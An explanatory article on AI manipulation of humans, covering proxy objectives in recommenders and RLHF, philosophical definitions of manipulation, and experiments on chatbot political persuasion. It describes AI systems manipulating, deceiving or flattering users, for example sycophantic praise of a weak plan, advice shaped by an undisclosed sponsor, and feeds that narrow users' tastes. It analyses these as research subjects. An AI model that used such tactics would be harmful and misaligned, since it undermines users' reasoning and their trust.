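# AI manipulation of humans and the problem of systems that lack human values

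## Objectives, training and the idea of alignment

AI manipulation of humans is influence by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Honest persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation can happen because someone directs the system to do it, or because the system's training rewards it. The second case is part of a wider concern in AI research about systems built to maximize a single quantity. Such an objective does not protect anything the quantity leaves out, which may include things people care about a great deal.

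### Objectives and proxies

Engineers build most modern AI systems by optimisation. They choose an objective, which is a quantity that a computer can calculate, and a training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to raise that quantity. For a chess program, the objective might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Chess is an easy case because winning is all that anyone wants from the program. For most purposes, nobody can write down what people want in a form that a computer can calculate, so engineers use a measurable substitute, called a proxy.

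Video recommendations are an everyday example. Viewers want, roughly, videos that are worth their time. No one can measure that directly, but a website can count clicks, and YouTube's suggestions once favoured the videos that drew them. According to a company blog post on how its recommendations work, YouTube discovered the problem in 2011. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match would click on a promising title and find a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and the click still counted. The company added viewing time to its signals in 2012, and the number of views fell by 20% at once. But viewing time also includes the hours people spend on random videos late at night and regret. YouTube therefore began to ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since most viewings produce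 no rating, a model predicts the rating the viewer would have given. This is probably closer to what viewers want than a click is, but it is still a proxy, because it predicts how someone would answer a survey.

The choice of a proxy also has a commercial side. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) give two compatible explanations for YouTube's move from clicks to viewing time. Viewing time may be a better sign that people found a video worth finishing, and it also brings in advertising revenue in a way that clicks do not. YouTube gave versions of both reasons when it announced the change, saying that more viewing meant happier viewers and more revenue for its partners. Gamba and colleagues regard it as unresolved whether viewing time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention and leave them with little afterwards.

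### Three kinds of system, and where people's responses enter

A recommender system decides which items to show a person and in what order. On a large platform it first retrieves a set of candidates from a catalogue that may run to hundreds of millions of items, then gives each candidate a score and ranks them. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes the core of the score on most social media as a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do:

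score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + w₄ · (predicted dwell time)

Dwell time is how long someone lingers on a post. Engineers set the weights (the w's), while the predictions come from a model trained on records of how similar users responded to similar posts. The details vary by platform. A video app in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) weights predicted viewing time, likes and shares. The social network X published its ranking code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the model predicts 15 actions, including negative ones such as blocks, mutes and reports.

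A recommender's training signal thus consists entirely of human responses. The system chooses what appears in the feed, and what users do with that feed becomes the data for later predictions. This method assumes that behaviour is a fair guide to what people want, but *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in large numbers, reflect fast emotional reactions more than considered ones.

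There is direct evidence of such a gap on at least one platform. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the angry material, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. The audit covers only Twitter as it was then, and other rankings may do better or worse.

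Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text. People contribute to this stage only through that text, which they did not write in response to the model. But the text includes flattery, propaganda and sales talk, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model can learn manipulative ways of writing just by imitating such material.

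A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers go on to reinforcement learning: training in which behaviour that earns a higher score, the reward, becomes more likely. In the classic version, human raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Asking people about every answer would be far too slow. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It assigns each answer a number r, and they fit it so that

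P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have the same r, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning the comparison. If A's r is higher by 2, A's chance is about 88%. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with a high r, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model that the first stage produced.

Here people rate the system's own output, and training treats their approval as a measure of the answer's quality. That measure is unreliable whenever a rater cannot tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. Some developers also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs up, so the person judging the answer is also the person it affects.

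Agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and today they are mostly language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Gamba and colleagues mention filtering content, negotiating prices and selecting services as tasks that people may hand to agents. In training, the reward often comes from checking the result, such as whether software passes its tests or an answer matches a known solution. Such a reward need not depend on human reactions, but it does when the task depends on people. An agent that negotiates a price succeeds when the other party agrees, and an agent that handles complaints might be rewarded according to the customer's rating, which makes the customer part of the environment that the agent can act on.

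### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The worry that a machine's objective may differ from what its owner wants is older than any of these systems. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) contains its best-known early statement. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In the article, which grew out of a December 1959 lecture, he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in.

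Wiener's main example was a program for playing checkers. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, describes how it worked. A full search of the game would have involved some 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, so the program looked a few moves ahead and judged the resulting positions by a weighted sum of board features. By playing many games, some against itself, it adjusted the weights and tried new features from a stockpile. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could beat their programmer. He took this to mean that they were no longer under their maker's effective control, at least in checkers.

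Wiener also argued that even if people can in principle understand any machine, they may understand it only after it has done damage. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that if we cannot intervene in time, we had better be sure that the purpose in the machine is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Later writers often omit the middle of this sentence, where Wiener explains that we cannot intervene because the action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to gather the information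 needed to stop it. His warning therefore applies much less to a machine that people can watch and correct.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged passage in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from those by rules the programmer set. Samuel wrote that believing otherwise means believing either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

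Samuel and Wiener did not really disagree about how the program worked. Samuel wrote the learning procedure, and the procedure produced the weights. The weights were new, as Wiener said, and they were also a consequence of Samuel's rules. But Samuel's reply does not address the bottle factory, where the machine needs no will or magic to ruin its owner because it does exactly what he told it to do. If nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in, the machine will not act on the owner's unstated wish to sell the bottles.

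Samuel's argument about responsibility was stronger. Wiener's article also compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters, and such language draws attention away from the people who chose the objective. Samuel held this view for decades. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", and in a draft of the same comments he objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". Carroll and colleagues, who study manipulation today, make a related point. They attribute "intent" to a system when it can be understood as planning how its behaviour serves an objective, but they add that this does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

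Samuel's phrase about rules laid down by the programmer has held up less well. Good (1962) already thought the saying that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do had "begun to wear thin", partly because of checkers programs. The developers of a language model write the training procedure, but what the model learns depends on more text than any of them could read and on the judgments of raters they may never meet. The result can still be traced back to people, but it is much harder to say that anyone foresaw it.

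Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value, and the name of the research field that works on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides alignment failures into two kinds. In a specification failure, people set the wrong objective, as the factory owner did. In a generalisation failure, the objective is right but the system learns to pursue something else. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) makes much the same division when it requires both the "outer" and the "inner" objectives of a system to match human values.

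There is less agreement on what a system should match. Wiener wrote of what we desire, while later descriptions of the problem refer to human values or the user's intentions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that these are different targets. A person can express an intention clearly and still be mistaken. If a chatbot agrees with a bad plan because the user asked it to, the user gets what they intended but perhaps not what they would value on reflection.

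### Two routes to manipulation

People can use an AI system to manipulate other people, for example by running a disinformation campaign or by giving a shop's AI sales assistant instructions, hidden from customers, to push a particular product. In such cases, the system may be aligned with its operator, in the sense that it does what the operator wants, and still harm the people it talks to.

Training can also produce manipulation that nobody asked for, which is the case Carroll and colleagues concentrate on. A system can learn to manipulate by imitating manipulative text or by optimising for human feedback, such as approval, clicks or viewing time. Their example is a recommender that draws users into a long video series, which they then keep watching because of the hours they have already put in. Such an incentive does not guarantee manipulation, since a system may have too little data or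 ability to discover it. The time span of the objective also matters, because no single recommendation can make anyone addicted, but a system scored over many steps could change a person gradually. When YouTube switched to viewing time, it began to rank a video partly by how much watching would follow it. This is a longer span than the next click, but it is not evidence that the ranking manipulated anyone.

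Rules on what operators may do can address deliberate misuse, but they do little about manipulative behavior that a system learned in training and its operator has not noticed. Real cases can fall between the two. YouTube did not ask for misleading thumbnails, but its ranking by clicks rewarded the people who made them. A company that keeps an objective after learning that it rewards manipulation can no longer say the result was unintended.

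## What counts as manipulation

Whether YouTube's ranking by clicks manipulated its viewers depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. "Influence that bypasses or impairs reasoning" is a serviceable short definition, but rival definitions classify ordinary cases differently. Robert Noggle, a philosopher who defends one of the rivals, surveys the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). In his running example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. If reasons fail and he does not want to use force, Irving might exaggerate the advantages of his option, make Tonya feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment. People call all of these manipulation, although they work in different ways.

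What manipulation is and when it is wrong are separate questions. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb is manipulating her, and many people would think he is right to do it. Cases like this are one reason most philosophers do not make wrongness part of the definition.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Coercion restricts people's options, whereas rational persuasion offers them reasons. Carroll and colleagues, following the philosopher Allen Wood, define coercion as limiting someone's acceptable choices to one. A person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint understands the situation and chooses sensibly.

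Manipulation is neither persuasion nor coercion, but the same is true of many other kinds of influence. Graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking may tell smokers nothing new, and dressing up for an interview gives the employer little evidence of what the applicant is like on other days. Few people would call either manipulation, so defining manipulation takes more than ruling out persuasion and coercion.

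Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false, and it does not require a false statement. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator can also influence someone through their emotions or habits without creating a false belief.

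The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence intended to get people to choose better. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting the healthier food at eye level, and a surgeon can nudge a patient towards an operation by saying that 90% of patients survive it instead of saying that 10% die. Defenders point out that some food has to go at eye level and that the surgeon has to phrase the figures somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door. There is no agreement on which nudges are manipulative, and the answer depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

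### Bypassing reason and inducing mistakes

Manipulation can plausibly work through the target's reason, although the simplest account says it bypasses reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Very little influence bypasses reason in this way, and none of Irving's tactics do. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. He is plausibly manipulating them, yet his plan works only if they infer that he is like them and conclude that this is a reason to vote for him.

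Gorin also has a counterexample to a broader definition, which says that manipulation either bypasses reason or subverts it by stopping it from doing its job. In the example, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, but then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Her reasoning has worked well throughout, but if she later read about the plot in his diary, she could fairly conclude that he had been manipulating her.

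One could reply that the man was only preparing to manipulate her. This is harder to say about another of Gorin's cases, in which a candidate who cares only about global warming argues persuasively for whatever other policies the polls favour, and her plan succeeds. Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons.

Other philosophers accept that manipulation works through reason. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. The difficulty is specifying which kinds of reasons count (moral, prudential, objective, subjective).

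Noggle's own account began as a theory of trickery. In 1996, he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of these ideals, as Shakespeare's Iago does when he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. In Noggle's version, the ideals are the manipulator's own, so Iago manipulates Othello only if he is trying to cause what he regards as a mistake. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant of recent attempts at a definition. Others, such as Jason Hanna, say that the mental state must actually be faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks. That version is easier to apply to machines, because researchers can check whether a recommender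 system's users end up with false beliefs, while it is hard to say what the system regards as a mistake.

The standard counterexample to the view that manipulation is trickery is open pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and need not create any false belief. Noggle replied in 2025 with the Mistake Account, on which pressure also works by causing a mistake. The target gives in against her better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. This does not seem to fit every case, because a parent who buys the phone after deciding that a quiet house is worth the money may have judged well.

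### Pressure and hidden influence

In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about informed consent, described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King called such cases manipulation, which they placed between persuasion and coercion on a scale of pressure.

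Iago is also a counterexample to the view that manipulation is pressure, because he tricks Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure reply that they never meant it to cover every case. Some use an either-or definition, such as Joel Rudinow's (1978), which defines manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Such definitions fit more examples, but they do not explain what trickery and pressure have in common. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) adds the practical objection that a designer who has to avoid several loosely related things may find that the requirements conflict, as when being transparent gets in the way of preventing harm. Shlomo Cohen (2025) abandons strict definitions and thinks that cases only resemble the clear examples of manipulation to a greater or lesser degree.

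Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more simply, as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition has been influential in writing about technology. It suits digital services, whose users rarely know why a particular item appeared on their screen. It also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

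In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues against the hidden-influence view using Anne Barnhill's case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends the weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that Mike does not manipulate Janice, because she can see exactly what he is doing. They say that he coerced her if she could not resist, and that otherwise she knowingly acted on a bad reason and the decision was her own. This reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

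Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden to count, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride stops manipulating once the buyer sees through him, although the salesman has done nothing differently. Klenk thinks this requirement also shifts responsibility onto the targets and makes it too easy for governments to educate the public instead of regulating companies. He grants that one could avoid the problem by counting any attempt to hide an influence, even a failed one, but notes that Susser and co-authors reject this. It also would not cover Mike, who is not trying to hide anything.

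### Careless influence

Klenk's alternative starts from what manipulators do not care about. A person M acts manipulatively towards a person S when two conditions hold:

(a) M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and

(b) M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Under this definition, whether M is manipulating someone depends on why M chose the method. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends reminders. If the designers chose reminders because they show users a reason to meditate, they are not manipulating anyone. They are manipulating users if they chose reminders to raise usage and would have kept them whether or not the reminders revealed such a reason. By the same test, Gorin's candidate is manipulating voters even though her arguments are good, because she would have used bad ones if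 those had won more votes.

*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes manipulators as indifferent, rather than careless, about showing people reasons, since real manipulators often plan with great care. It also replaces the manipulator's aim with the function of the influence. A subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, even if no individual designer wanted that. Klenk applies the same idea to YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. Their function is to keep people watching, and no part of how a video is chosen serves to show viewers a reason to watch it. Predicted star ratings complicate this a little because they track what viewers approve of afterwards, but nobody shows viewers a predicted rating as a reason to watch.

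The main objection is that this covers too much. It counts most sellers as manipulators, because they do not choose their methods to reveal a buyer's reasons. It also counts parents who use whatever works to get a small child to do something. Klenk accepts these consequences. He treats manipulation as a neutral term and holds that much of it may be permissible. But then a regulator cannot conclude that anything is wrong with a system just because it is manipulative. Klenk says the risk of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative is still an unsolved problem.

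### Definitions made for machines

Most of these accounts assume that the manipulator has intentions, which is a problem when design is automated. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to random groups of users to see which performs better, and software can run the test and install the winner without anyone's involvement. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* describes a designer who only wants a good page but ends up with one that exploits its visitors. Many people would call that page manipulative, even though nobody intended it to exploit anyone.

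*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by defining manipulation without referring to intent. Under its definition, an AI system that acts by producing language manipulates a person if the person's response benefits the system and at least one of these is true: the system bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person came to have a faulty mental state, or the person would be worse off for not complying. These three conditions correspond to the bypassing, trickery and pressure accounts. A response benefits the system if it serves the objective the system is trained to pursue, whether or not the system has feelings.

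Carroll and colleagues point out that a model's objective does not always explain its behaviour. The model may also be imitating its training text, so one has to consider imitation too. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broad and could class a story as manipulation for playing on its readers' emotions.

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how one could measure each. They do not settle on a single definition.

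A system has an incentive to influence people if changing their beliefs, preferences or behaviour would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives with causal diagrams of the training setup. A system with this incentive will not necessarily manipulate people, and manipulation is possible without it, since even an untrained system could behave manipulatively by an extraordinary fluke.

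Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware of this can mislead, because they may be wrong about how the system works and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. An indirect measure is how well they understand the system, for instance whether they can predict what it will do, but even the designers of a complex recommender do not fully understand it. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think that manipulation probably requires covertness. They call an influence that people know about persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they do not. The example of Janice's weekend with her father is as awkward for this view as it is for the view of Susser and her co-authors.

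Measuring harm requires comparing how people fare with how they would have fared otherwise, and that alternative is hard to define. If the baseline is the person's state before using the system, every change looks like harm, including learning something from the news. Some researchers instead estimate how people's preferences would have shifted without the recommender. But without it, people could have seen random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's app or no app at all, and they might have become more polarised anyway. Other researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would include a tutoring program that puts mathematics exercises in an order that helps pupils learn.

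*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what people end up believing or doing, as when someone loses their savings in a bad investment. Process harm comes from how they were influenced. A chatbot that exploits someone's biases or misrepresents the facts undermines that person's ability to decide, even when the decision turns out well. El-Sayed and colleagues count both methods as manipulative and contrast them with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and trustworthy evidence.

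A definition based on process is practical because we can apply it to a conversation before anyone has lost money. Google DeepMind's experiments on AI influence use a definition of this kind. But it misses cases like Gorin's, because a system that gave only sound arguments would not count as manipulative, even if it chose them purely for their effect.

### How a machine can intend something

Carroll and colleagues want a definition of manipulation to include some notion of intent, because otherwise it would cover accidents. A system trying random actions during training may take a covert, harmful action that earns it reward, and never repeat it. Requiring intent would limit the definition to systems that reliably act on their incentives.

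Intent is a fairly loose requirement for manipulation even among people. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne considers this manipulation even though Joan doesn't consciously intend to cause guilt. If she is right, requiring machines to have a conscious plan would set a stricter test for manipulation than the one we apply to people.

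Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner have given conditions for intent that refer only to choices, predictions and scores. As Carroll and colleagues summarise them, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, it could have done something else, and the action was at least as good as any alternative in terms of expected utility. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

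where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P is the probability that the agent's model of the world gives to each outcome, and U is the value of that outcome according to its objective.

Suppose a video feed is designed to maximize viewing time and can show either a calm clip or an alarming one. Its model predicts another 4 minutes of viewing after the calm clip and 6 after the alarming one. If the feed shows the alarming clip, it meets all three conditions, so it intended to show that clip, but not necessarily to alarm the viewer. Henry Ashton, who co-wrote Carroll's paper, bases his definition of an intended result on criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. A feed that records only viewing time cannot observe alarm, so by Ashton's definition it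 intended the extra viewing, and the alarm was a side effect.

Evidence can also come from how a system reacts when circumstances change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if people learn to ignore one tactic and the system switches to another that influences them just as much, the switch would look like the result of planning. Such a system behaves as if it were pursuing the incentive, whether or not it has desires or experiences.

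These tests are hard to carry out on the systems that matter most. If a language model has a model of the world, it is implicit in billions of numbers, not set out in a table of probabilities and values that an examiner could read. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside such models, may eventually help, but for now claims about a model's intent are mostly inferences from its behaviour.

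### Six test cases

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see in particular cases:

- An organ-donor form registers everyone who does not opt out.
- Someone openly tells a friend that she ought to feel terrible about missing a party.
- A chatbot answers a question about a heater with true facts, but only the favourable ones.
- A chatbot that was trained on user ratings calls a weak business plan brilliant. This is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.
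- A feed gradually narrows a person's tastes, because it is easier to hold the attention of predictable users.
- A chatbot gives shopping advice without mentioning that a manufacturer pays for its recommendations.

The verdicts in the table are based on the wording of each account, and defenders of an account might dispute some of them. For the two cases without an AI system, the last column uses the influencer's goal instead of the system's objective.

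| Case | Bypassing or subverting reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Careless influence | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ-donor default | Arguably, as it works through inertia | No | No | If people overlook it | Yes, if chosen because it works | If it bypasses deliberation |
| Open guilt trip | If guilt clouds her judgment | If the guilt is excessive | Yes | No | Yes, if chosen because it works | Yes |
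| One-sided true facts | Yes | Yes, if they mislead | No | Yes, unless the selection is obvious | Yes | Yes, if they mislead |
| Flattering answer | Yes, if the user relies on it | Yes | No | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Feed that makes users predictable | Probably | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Undisclosed sponsor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot with an undisclosed sponsor is the clearest case. It counts as manipulation on every account except the pressure account, which was never meant to cover everything. If the sponsor's product is the best one for the shopper, there is no outcome harm, but there is still process harm, because she thought the advice was impartial and had no reason to discount it. If the chatbot tells her about the payment, it no longer manipulates her on the hidden-influence view, but on Klenk's view it still does if the payment decides what it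 recommends.

The donor default is more controversial. Carroll and colleagues mention it as a manipulation that one might consider beneficial. Making people donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, because of inertia and the effort of changing a default (their text swaps "opt-in" and "opt-out"). Under Klenk's definition, officials who choose a default simply because it is effective are manipulating people. Anyone who finds such a default acceptable must reject his definition or accept that some manipulation is harmless. On the hidden-influence view, the default would not count as manipulation if the form carried a prominent notice.

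The accounts differ most on the guilt trip, because it is a textbook case of pressure but is not hidden. Whether it counts as manipulation also depends heavily on whether the friend deserves to feel guilty. If she had promised to come and bring the cake, some guilt would be appropriate, and the trickery account would not count it as a faulty emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a similar point, that making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulative if what she plans is seriously immoral.

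Accurate statements can still manipulate if they are one-sided. The chatbot says nothing false about the heater, but it directs attention away from things that matter for the choice, which is one of the faults on Noggle's list. A lawyer in court also presents one side, but everyone there knows it and the other side will answer. Someone who asks a chatbot a neutral question has no warning that the answer is one-sided.

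If the business plan in the flattery case were actually brilliant, the praise would be true and the user would have no false belief. On the trickery account, nothing would be wrong. On Klenk's account, the answer would still be manipulative if the system praises plans because praise earns high ratings and would have praised a bad plan just as warmly. This seems right to the extent that the user cannot learn anything from such praise. But it also means that one has to see how the system responds to bad plans to spot the manipulation, because a single answer is not enough.

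The feed is the hardest case because a taste for one kind of video is not a false belief, and it is unclear what would make it a faulty desire. The four features from Carroll and colleagues are more useful here than a yes or no answer. There is an incentive to narrow users' tastes, because predictable behaviour can help increase engagement. Covertness is high, since users will hardly notice a gradual change. Harm depends on what they would have watched otherwise. Showing intent would require evidence that the system reliably acts on the incentive, since tastes can also narrow by themselves.

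### Choosing a definition for a purpose

A definition based on process works best for experiments with chatbots. Two people can read the same transcript and check whether the chatbot misstated a fact or exploited a fear. Researchers can then count how often a system uses such tactics and separately measure whether the tactics change anyone's mind. Both measurements are needed because a clumsy attempt at manipulation may fail, and honest arguments may change many minds.

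This does not work for recommender systems, because each recommendation looks harmless by itself and there is no argument to read. For these systems, it makes more sense to look for incentives, measure changes in users against a baseline the researchers state openly, and ask Klenk's question about why an item was shown.

The hidden-influence view is a good basis for disclosure rules because it explains what is wrong with an undisclosed sponsor and suggests the remedy. But it is of little use against a companion app that sends users undisguised pleas not to leave.

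Intent is also a difficulty for legislators because it is hard to prove, even for people. Carroll and colleagues note that financial regulators require market manipulation to be intentional in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. If a law on AI required a manipulative intention, a company could escape it by letting an automated test choose its web pages. Sunstein, who has proposed a legal right against manipulation, thinks lawmakers can use a definition that only approximates the everyday concept, as long as it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments ought to regulate.

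## How much AI conversation changes beliefs and choices

Most of what researchers know about the strength of AI influence comes from studies of chatbots that argue openly for a position. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rate it again. A control group has no such conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, which includes the results of both fair and unfair persuasion.

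### Voters and policy issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments of this kind, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss political issues from a list of 707 with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved opinions 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. Conversation with the same model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than the message did, depending on the model.

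Hause Lin and colleagues published a study of elections in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In its main experiment, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe it in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points, and by more among people who had initially favored the other candidate. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

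Lin and colleagues found larger effects outside the presidential race. According to Scientific American, they repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that opposition supporters in those countries moved by up to 10 points. Roughly one in ten participants there changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. The largest shift was among some 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics. People are probably easier to persuade on questions they have thought about less, and most Americans in 2024 already had firm opinions about Trump.

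David Rand, a senior author of both papers, cautioned that people may not vote the way they say they intend to. Participants in the election study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the study did not test hidden influence.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models had the largest effects and xAI's Grok the smallest.

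### Debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who persuade for a living or for sport, which is a harder test than a comparison with campaign advertisements. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were writing to a human or a machine.

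The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel and the top 87 of 1,154 entrants in a tournament. They also included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, had around eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

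| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey-panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help 43 of the debaters catch up with the AI. They gave them a tool that let them practise against it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the tool. When the researchers estimated each experiment separately, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it. The debaters themselves improved by about one point, a change small enough to be due to chance.

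In the last experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The sums were tiny, and everyone had to type their messages to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than their canvassers, and that the AI may not outperform persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

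Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues summarise that work as showing that the effects on attitudes and actions can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information do less to make people act. For the donation experiment, they therefore told the AI to use information specifically about what a donation achieves.

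### Why the chatbots persuade

The 2025 experiments compared eight sets of instructions for chatbots. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as statistics or historical events. Across the sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

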